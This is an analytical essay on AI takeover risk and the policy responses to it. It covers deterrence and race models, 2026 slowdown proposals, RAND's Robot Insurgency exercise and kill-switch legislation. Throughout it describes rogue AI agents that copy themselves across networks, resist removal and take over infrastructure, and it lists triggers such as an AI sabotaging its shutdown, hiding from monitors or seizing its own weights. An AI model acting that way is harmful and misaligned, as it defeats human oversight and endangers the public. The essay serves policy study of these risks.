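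Hendrycks and colleagues, including former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, propose relying on threats, which don't require a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using anything from covert cyberattacks to missiles aimed at data centres. Knowing this would deter each state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

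Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would work. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI project, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to stop a rival from gaining an advantage.

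In the game, at q = 20%, a state whose rival is already racing gets −1.2 if it joins in. Suppose that sabotage always restored the mutual halt, but carried a probability w of a war as bad as the AI catastrophe. Sabotage would then be worth 4 − 14w, so the state would do better to sabotage its rival if the chance of war was below 37%. If a government would carry out its threat at those odds, the threat might well deter its rivals, but any misunderstanding could be disastrous.

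Sabotage also depends on knowing what a rival is doing, so it faces the same difficulties as inspection. It is also meant to stop a bid for dominance. If two states advanced side by side, neither might alarm the other enough to provoke an attack, and both could develop a dangerous AI.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

By autumn 2026 the leaders of several AI companies were asking for help to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had also asked the industry to slow down.

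*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists leaders at Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. None of these companies offered to stop while the others carried on, which is how players in the two-state game would behave if they put the risk above 1/15 and didn't trust each other. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had instead stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

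President Trump refused within days. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he also said the United States must keep its lead over China. He held the same position on 19 November, when he addressed a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him calling superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, "almost completely good" and opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He added that AI's bad elements needed careful management.

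Trump is hardly an NPC, since he heard the warning, disagreed with it and acted on his own view. His statements fit a player who thinks q is small and expects to win, and whose best strategy in the game is therefore to race. Protest could still change his policy by making it unpopular, and the Democrats' victories in November have made safety legislation more likely. But a law that a reluctant president had to carry out would be a weak basis for promises to China.

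Trump's alternative for American companies was self-regulation. At the end of September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord that he described as morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists the companies' promises: strong internal controls to track what their AI can do, teams to run them, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. The companies later agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could catch some of the problems that OpenAI's own staff missed in 2026. But none of the promises limits how capable a model may be or how soon a company may train the next one. They are also voluntary, so a company that broke one would face embarrassment but no penalty.

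In late September, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Bessent later said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

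When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi also told Trump that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Chinese state news agency account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the military agreement was unrelated to competition over AI. Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

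These agreements cover how states use AI and what they tell each other after an accident, so both countries can comply while still racing to develop it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on what counts as serious. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 breaches would clearly have met that standard.

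Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thought the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. He still valued the talks as a way to build confidence. That could matter, because in the game a small gain in trust can make halting the better choice. If both governments put q at 20%, they need only 29% confidence in each other, but at Trump's apparent estimate no amount of trust would be enough.

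On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He asked Congress for something less drastic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for legislation:

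- companies must assess the risks before they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before they release it, and must disclose serious incidents;
- the government, or outsiders it approves, must test and audit the models, with the power to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable;
- independent evaluators must have access similar to an employee's;
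- after a large jump in ability, companies must wait about 60 to 90 days, or longer if the regulator says so, before using the new model to improve the next one;
- models must meet safety and security standards that rise with their abilities, and the government can stop the training or use of those that don't.

A few hours later, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman responded in an essay that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to ...", and that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This went further than Amodei in one respect, since a limit on capability would apply even to an AI that had passed every safety test. But the passages quoted in *The Business Times* don't specify who would set the limit or how anyone would enforce it.

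Other people who worry about takeover thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, speaks for the group behind *AI 2027*. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In the terms of the game, the pause is a way to raise China's estimate of t, at the risk that China would use the time to catch up.

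In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good safety practices. Zvi replies that to do this Anthropic has to race to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race as well. He also thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

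### Whether a partial slowdown would be enough

A critic of takeover stories can accept that a full halt is unlikely and argue that people don't need one. Safety work and defences need to be ready when dangerous AI arrives, and even an incomplete slowdown can provide more time to prepare them. The chip supply and the ability to train the best models are concentrated, so a few laws could affect most of the leading developers.

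How much this helps depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and every extra year of work halves it. A three-month delay would cut it to about 17%, and a two-year delay would cut it to 5%. Getting below 1% would take more than four years. Amodei seems to think the right choices could make the risks very small without a long delay. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, a domestic slowdown alone would use up the lead while most of the risk remained.

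Unlike a simple delay, Amodei's waiting period would do most to slow the kind of runaway progress that leaves people no time to react in *AI 2027*. If a company takes six months to produce each generation of its models, a 90-day wait would stretch this to about nine months. But if AI took over the research and could produce a new generation every month, the same wait would stretch one month to four. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because companies could keep working with their older models during the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would stretch a one-month generation to only about six weeks.

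States might also cooperate on safety while competing in everything else. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety could succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail, because it makes whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. Such research needs far fewer inspections than a halt, and a state benefits from its rival's AI being safe even if it doesn't trust the rival at all.

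Making AI safer can also make the race more attractive. If a partial slowdown reduced q from 20% to 5%, racing alone would be worth 4.25, so a mutual halt would no longer be stable. The world would still be better off than in the original race, with two racing states getting 0.45 each instead of −1.2. But each state would now race because it thought the danger was small, and a government that had underestimated q would have little reason to stop and check.

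## What governments could do against an AI already loose

No government has yet had to fight an AI that spreads from computer to computer and resists removal, so the evidence on how one would cope comes from exercises and technical studies. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has produced both. To resist successfully, people would have to notice an attack while they could still interfere, and then have a way of interfering that works. RAND's exercise is mostly about the first condition, and a later RAND paper is mostly about the second.

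### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which small groups were asked to advise the President during an imaginary attack. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 people in each group and 50 in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, including seven "principals", who were senior enough to attend a real meeting of this kind. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The third group included only one official, and the fourth consisted entirely of officials.

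Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who meet to advise the President in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Adviser. The participants had to work out what was happening, discuss the options their imaginary staff gave them, and recommend a course of action. The game was set about a year in the future, with roughly today's politics and security weaknesses.

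In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups discussed who was likely responsible, because most of their next steps depended on it. If China had attacked, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

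Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They moved towards more aggressive measures because they feared further attacks. All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which machines those were, and they would have needed the cooperation of the companies that made and ran them, some of which were foreign.

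The game's second turn is set a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

Every group now wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Every group also wanted to work with other countries, including China, and wished somebody had already set up a private channel to Beijing. They expected that the AI had compromised much of the country's infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy repair, and wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

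One group realised that the AI had probably also compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to organise all this. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI competitor* compares fighting such an AI to a game of chess in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only their own pieces and the enemy's pawns. An AI that could listen to its opponents' plans wouldn't have to guess them, and could think further ahead instead. The essay recommends secure communications for the most important decision-makers. That would help a committee keep its plans secret, but it would still have to pass instructions to thousands of companies and local officials.

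Two of the groups discussed what ordinary people would do. Some participants thought the government might ask civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery and make the damage worse. They did not settle this, but both sides assumed the public would react.

Many participants thought existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as far as the one in the game. They most wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI and trace an attack quickly, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The game allows a week to find the culprit, which may be optimistic, since OpenAI needed nine days in July 2026 to trace a much smaller attack to its own agents.

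A real government would also have to tell the attack apart from ordinary failures. In November 2026, attacks and outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the news channel CNN, among others. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Trump administration investigated and insisted the incidents were unrelated. That may well be right, but the first days of a coordinated attack could look much like these incidents.

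### What the exercise can show

The people in Robot Insurgency are plainly not NPCs, but the AI's actions are scripted like an NPC's. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so by the second turn, a week later, the agents have spread around the world whatever the participants recommended in the first. This would happen even if a group had isolated exactly the right data centres on the first day.

The exercise therefore can't show whether early action would have contained the AI. In the second turn, participants were pessimistic about a situation in which containment had already failed. The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people would ask for, where they would disagree, and what they would find missing. These results are fairly convincing because all four groups ran into several of the same problems. But RAND mostly invited people with an interest in AI or relevant duties, who may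 have been quicker than other officials to accept that a rogue AI could be responsible.

Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again with better-developed options. They suggested giving future participants a tool for tracing the attack quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to help show whether either makes a difference. Another improvement would be to have a person play the AI and respond to each move. Even then, the AI would do only what a person had thought of, and a referee would have to decide whether it worked. The 25 or so tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* have the same limits.

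AI companies hold exercises too, but apparently with a different aim. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes executives preparing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and many people in the industry expect a major event within six to 12 months. They are concentrating on educating members of Congress, who would write the laws afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable.

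The companies' planners expect Democrats to try to shut AI down after such an event, and to have trouble doing so. Slowing the construction of data centres could damage a fragile economy, and anyone can already download many capable models. The companies have an interest in this conclusion, but the point about downloadable models is correct.

### Three measures of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), who also helped write the report on Robot Insurgency, examined what a counterattack might involve. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world or soon would, could survive without people to maintain it, and threatened an imminent catastrophe. He considered only measures that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice.

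The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead explodes in space, and the pulse can damage power grids, telecommunications and computers on the ground. The aim would be to destroy the hardware the AI runs on, or at least its electricity supply. Only the President could order this, because it would mean using American nuclear weapons.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would cut off people's power and communications over huge areas, along with everything that depends on them. Vermeer is unsure that it would damage the AI as much, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, data centres may offer more protection than most buildings, and nobody can find out how well the method works without trying it. A strong pulse would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, so reaching a tenth of the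 world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might respond in kind. Even if they didn't, people could end up without the computers and electricity they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI.

A global internet shutdown would be less destructive. It would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep existing copies from coordinating. But nobody has the power to order one. Large backbone companies help route data across the internet, and most of them are probably outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is more concentrated. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all of these servers went offline, however, stored copies of their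 records would keep most of the system working for about a day. After that, an AI could still use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for people's convenience.

The physical connections are even harder to shut off. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points worldwide, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Data also travels by satellite and over companies' private lines. Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything fast enough to matter.

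A successful internet shutdown would disrupt payments, traffic control, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. It would also take away people's main way of organising a response. The shutdown would contain the AI, but the AI would keep running on the machines it had already taken, and people would have to find and remove it without using the internet.

The third measure is to use other AI systems against the rogue one, specialised tools with little freedom to set their own goals. Edward Geist, a colleague of Vermeer's, suggested "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power so that the rogue AI had less. A "hunter/killer AI" would delete the rogue AI wherever it found it. A government could order the release of these systems, presumably with help from a company able to build them.

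Both tools would have to break into computers that belong to other people. Vermin would slow those computers down for their owners as well as for the AI, and might be hard to remove afterwards. Vermeer suggests building in a way to switch them off, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A more basic problem with the hunter is that it may lose to an opponent with no such limits if people keep it under tight control, but may become a second rogue AI if they give it enough independence to win. Its biggest advantage is that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen computing power.

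Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but highly speculative. He also suggests using the measures in layers, starting with specialised AI, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse for last. The order matters because the hunters can't easily reach new machines or receive instructions without the internet, and a pulse could destroy the data centres they run on.

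He concludes that existing tools probably cannot reliably defeat an AI that has already spread worldwide. Governments should therefore agree on a response with their partners in advance and, above all, prevent such a spread.

This weakens the resistance claim, but only at its last stage. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or dividing up a network, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He expects these to be critical parts of a real response. Many of his doubts also depend on what a very capable AI might be able to do. A weaker one might not know how to operate without the naming system or be able to repair its own hardware.

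Even an unreliable weapon could deter an AI weighing its chances. If an internet shutdown would stop one in five takeover attempts that would otherwise succeed, an AI's chance of success would fall from 35% to 28%, below the 30% threshold in the earlier example. But the threat also has to be credible, which is difficult when carrying it out would hurt people badly.

### When people can just unplug it

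The usual reply is that people could pull the plug. That is a good answer for an AI in a single data centre, because one company owns the machines, and its staff know where they are and can switch them off without asking anyone else. OpenAI could deactivate the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face because it was still on computers OpenAI controlled.

Once copies of an AI are running on many owners' machines, people have to find each copy, persuade or compel its owner to act, and keep the AI from coming back. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," says Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. She points out that AI already runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres.

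Suppose that a rogue AI doubles its number of copies every day, and that people then remove a fraction r of them. The number of copies is multiplied by 2(1 − r) each day, so it falls only if people remove more than half of them daily. If they remove 60%, the number shrinks by a fifth every day. If they started when there were 10 copies, they would get rid of the AI in about 11 days. If they started 17 days later, they would face about 1.3 million copies and need about nine weeks, assuming they could still remove 60% a day. They probably couldn't, because they would now be dealing with thousands of computer owners in many countries, and if they removed only 40% a day, the AI would keep spreading.

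The doubling could not continue for long. The most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, so a full copy couldn't run on a phone. The number of suitable data centres is limited, and their owners have good reason to notice if somebody else is using their expensive equipment. This is one of the critics' better arguments, and it means finding every copy would be easier than Wilson's remark suggests. But an AI with money could rent chips like any other customer, and the owner would then have no obvious reason to investigate. It might also leave behind smaller programs that could run almost anywhere and fetch a full copy later.

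Early shutdown is also cheaper. Suppose that closing one data centre for a while costs $10 million, a worldwide shutdown costs $100 billion, and staff receive an alert that an AI may have escaped. If p is the chance that ignoring the alert will lead to a worldwide shutdown, waiting has an expected cost of p × $100 billion. Closing the data centre costs less on average whenever p is above 0.01%, or one in 10,000, so it can be worthwhile even if thousands of alerts are false for each one that would have led to a worldwide shutdown.

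If the company that owns the data centre would have to pay only $1 billion of the cost of a worldwide shutdown, it will close the data centre only when p is above 1%. For any risk between 0.01% and 1%, the company saves money by waiting while everyone else is worse off. So OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its test continue could have been sensible for the company but bad for the world. A law could correct this by making companies pay for more of the damage or by letting somebody else order the data centre to close.

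Another advantage of early isolation is that a government can disconnect the building a dangerous program is in without knowing who built the program or what its goals are. Isolation was one of the steps that the participants in Robot Insurgency would have taken no matter who was attacking.

### Whether the United States is better prepared than in 2024

Others had complained about the lack of a plan before RAND's participants did. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would handle three hypothetical emergencies. In one, a company uses AI to speed up its AI research and loses control of the resulting system. In another, a foreign state steals a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons.

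A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second and third emergencies are both difficult because anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run a copy, and nobody can recall the weights once they are out. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended that in the first 48 hours of a loss-of-control emergency the government should stop further development of the AI, secure its weights, and bring together experts on AI and national security. In the longer term, they thought the government might take over the development of such systems and seek a treaty with China.

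They found weaknesses at every stage before that. Company researchers would probably see the danger first, but President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report the results of safety tests, which might not cover something alarming that a researcher noticed outside a formal test. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not understand why an AI that was good at AI research was a threat to national security. If the warning got through, there was no plan to follow, and the government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention risks from AI.

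Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with company researchers, a hotline with trained staff, government auditors inside the companies, an office for AI emergencies, written plans, and drills to test them. A hotline could prevent serious delays. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for about 36 hours, three quarters of the time that the 48-hour plan allows.

Since 2024, President Trump has repealed Biden's order, ending even the reporting duties that Wasil and colleagues considered too weak. But there has been progress elsewhere. Outside evaluators now work inside OpenAI, though at the company's invitation rather than as government auditors. The planned incident channel between the United States and China resembles the one RAND's participants wished they had.

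The US also has plans for a "black"-level cyberattack, one that could threaten the government's stability or cripple critical infrastructure, according to a Newsweek report reposted by seemorerocks in *The US has drawn up emergency plans*. Such plans could help in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, when the country has to keep its water and power running whoever is responsible. They would help less in the second turn unless they also explained how to trace and remove an AI that was copying itself. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) calls on developers to do part of that job by preparing fast and flexible ways to contain their systems.

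### Who would have the power to order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, would fill part of this gap. Companies would have to keep the ability to limit, suspend or turn off their AI. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that could lead to an order, including an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count.

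Several of these events could come before any copies escape, when a shutdown would be least disruptive. The government would respond in steps, and might first tell a company to restrict access or disable one ability. It could also require the company to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. That would partly address the concern, raised in ITPro by Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight.

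The bill's long reporting deadline is a weakness. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast, while in Robot Insurgency the agents spread around the world in about a week. The government might hear about an attack sooner by other means, but it couldn't count on that.

The bill also covers only commercial AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. Homeland Security would have to rely on the company to carry out the order. The company could shut down copies on its own servers, but the bill gives nobody control over stolen copies or models that people have downloaded and run themselves. The Kill Switch Act could therefore help stop one company's AI early, but it would offer little help in the worldwide emergency that Vermeer studied.

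A different proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch on any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that nobody knew how far the requirement would extend, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that checks prescriptions. He suggested a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

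Paul had a point about the wording, but a bill could exempt prescription software and still cover the most powerful systems, for example by using cost and revenue tests like those in the Kill Switch Act. The dispute also shows that a shutdown law can fail even when everyone involved says they want to keep AI safe.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government step in even earlier. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Any of these bills would need the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost their majority. Giella thinks he may have to reconsider on AI because it is one of the few subjects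 with support in both parties.

US state governors may already have more power to act against a loose AI than the federal government does. Many state laws let a governor declare an emergency over any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and then suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor might try to use such a law to close a data centre. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that the same powers could allow sweeping and perhaps irreversible measures when there is no real emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several states limited their governors' powers only after the governors had used them. Cato wants states to set objective conditions now for declaring an AI emergency, and to limit the powers' scope and duration.

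Clear written conditions could also make a response faster. An official who has to decide in the middle of the night whether an odd event in a data centre is an emergency will probably hesitate, and written conditions would remove some of the doubt. But if the conditions require firm proof of harm, the official may have to wait until the easiest time to act has passed.

### Kill switches as political leverage

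A kill switch can change how companies behave even if nobody uses it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI competitor* proposes giving switches to many people, including developers, company leaders, board members and politicians. Any of them could threaten to shut down a company's AI if the company ignored a serious safety problem. At present, a worried researcher can complain, resign or talk to the press. A switch would let the researcher force the company to respond, which would give the company a reason to deal with problems before anyone threatened a shutdown.

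However, people could misuse the switches. If 20 people each had a 2% chance of pressing theirs needlessly in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A company that lost its service about every three years because of bad judgement, blackmail or a stolen password would soon demand the switches back. Requiring any two people to act together would reduce the annual chance of a needless shutdown to about 6%, if their mistakes are independent.

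But it would also make the switch less useful in a real emergency. Suppose only three of the 20 have seen evidence of danger, and each has a 30% chance of acting on it. There is a 66% chance that at least one will act, but only a 22% chance that two or more will. The first person to notice a problem would again have to persuade colleagues, which is the stage at which Buck Shlegeris expects warnings to fail.

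The essay also suggests that the United States and China hold switches that can shut down each other's AI laboratories, with an international agency to verify the arrangement and regular tests of the switches. This would be a gentler version of the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because a government that feared a rival's project could turn it off without firing missiles. Restarting a laboratory is also easier than rebuilding one, so a mistake would be less likely to start a war.

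Each government would have to trust the other not to use the switches for its own advantage, such as just before an important training run or during a crisis over Taiwan. Shutting down data centres that the armed forces or hospitals also relied on would be an attack, so the switches would be safest in data centres used only to develop new AI. They would also work only on declared laboratories, so a state could cheat by building another in secret.

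## Whether defences built in advance would hold

The ways of fighting a rogue AI that has already spread are unreliable, so much depends on the defences people build beforehand. Vitalik Buterin's objection to the *AI 2027* scenario concerns these defences. In *My response to AI 2027*, he sets aside whether the scenario's dates are right and focuses on how the AI wins. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin finds it implausible that people with such technology would be no better protected against disease in 2030 than they are today.

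He doesn't expect an easy victory. A full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but a high chance that the attack would at least partly fail might deter the AI from trying. To protect more than a small community of hobbyists, he says, defences need three preconditions. They concern Consensus-1, the joint successor of the American and Chinese AIs in the race ending:

- local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all;
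- Consensus-1 can't immediately hack the defences of every other country or city;
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way. Some countries run their police nationally and others locally. Governments could all depend on one supplier, or they could combine local and open-source technology. Pessimists often treat the other two as hopeless, and much of his essay argues that they aren't.

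### How many people would need protection from disease

The attack in *AI 2027* depends on infecting almost everyone before anybody notices. Buterin would make that harder with filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps to clean indoor air, sensors that detect people's infections within hours, monitoring for unfamiliar viruses, and ways to strengthen the immune system. Most of these defences would work without anyone knowing which disease to expect.

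He roughly estimates that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, which is about as contagious as measles, the three measures would reduce that number to 15/18, or about 0.8. Each case would then lead to less than one new case on average, and the outbreak would die out.

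These are guesses, and Buterin puts the combined reduction at 10 to 20 times. With a tenfold reduction, each infected person would still infect 1.5 others, so the disease would keep spreading. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't overlap, but somebody already quarantined at home gains little from clean air at the office.

Coverage is a bigger problem. If 90% of people have the full protection, the other 10% have none, and everyone mixes evenly, the average is

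15 × (0.1 + 0.9/18) = 2.25.

The disease still spreads, mostly because a tenth of people are unprotected. About 99% would need protection to bring the average number of new infections per case below 1. If each case led to 3 others without protection, instead of 15, protecting about 71% would be enough. The assumption that people mix evenly is also generous, because unprotected people tend to live near one another. In a city that had installed nothing, each case would still lead to 15 more.

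Incomplete protection still slows an outbreak. After five rounds of infection, one case would lead to about 760,000 new ones at the original rate but only about 58 at the reduced rate of 2.25. People can use the extra time only if they know about the outbreak, so the monitoring may be more valuable than the filters. Monitoring also needs far less than 99% coverage, since one alarm can be enough to warn everybody.

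Buterin expects installation to be quick in the world of *AI 2027*. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. But the scenario's factories go up in special zones where governments have waived the rules, while the filters would have to go into hundreds of millions of existing buildings with as many owners. Before Covid-19 the United States didn't buy enough masks, which need no installation. Robots would make the work cheaper, but somebody would still have to order it before the danger was obvious.

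### Whether AI helps cyberdefenders or attackers

Buterin thinks defenders will eventually win in cybersecurity. If only attackers have a superintelligent bug-finder, they can find many flaws, but if such tools are widely available, developers can use them to find and fix flaws before release. He cites a fall in errors per thousand lines of the best code, but the figures are weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled them. He expects bugs to survive in unimportant software and wherever people can't specify exactly what they want, but says neither exception covers a system that keeps people alive.

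He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent AIs can't write code without such flaws, superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes. This argument works against anyone who thinks a superintelligence could do everything else but couldn't secure a power station. It doesn't show that the AIs would do this work honestly, or that power stations would replace their old equipment in time.

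An experiment came close to testing the first half of his argument. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations, mostly technology firms, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was far better than its publicly available rivals at finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers didn't have it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organisations with Chinese firms, which couldn't use the model. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they were no slower to fix the ones outsiders reported.

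The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the share fell only because more flaws were disclosed. Mosk calls the fall suggestive rather than established. He also found no drop in the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. He expects any such drop to take longer, because attackers had probably developed most of that period's zero-days before the programme began.

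So when only defenders had the best AI, they found many more flaws, and attacks on them didn't noticeably increase. This gives Buterin's argument some support, but in *AI 2027* the attacker has the best AI. Fixing flaws may also be harder than finding them. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the 13 organisations disclosed only about 470 extra flaws a month.

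Meanwhile, criminals and spies were using other models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an AI framework its analysts found on an exposed server. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the framework compares popular web software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes an attack and launches it without human help. Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. One month may be unusual, and Google sells AI tools for defence, but the framework shows how a security update can help attackers.

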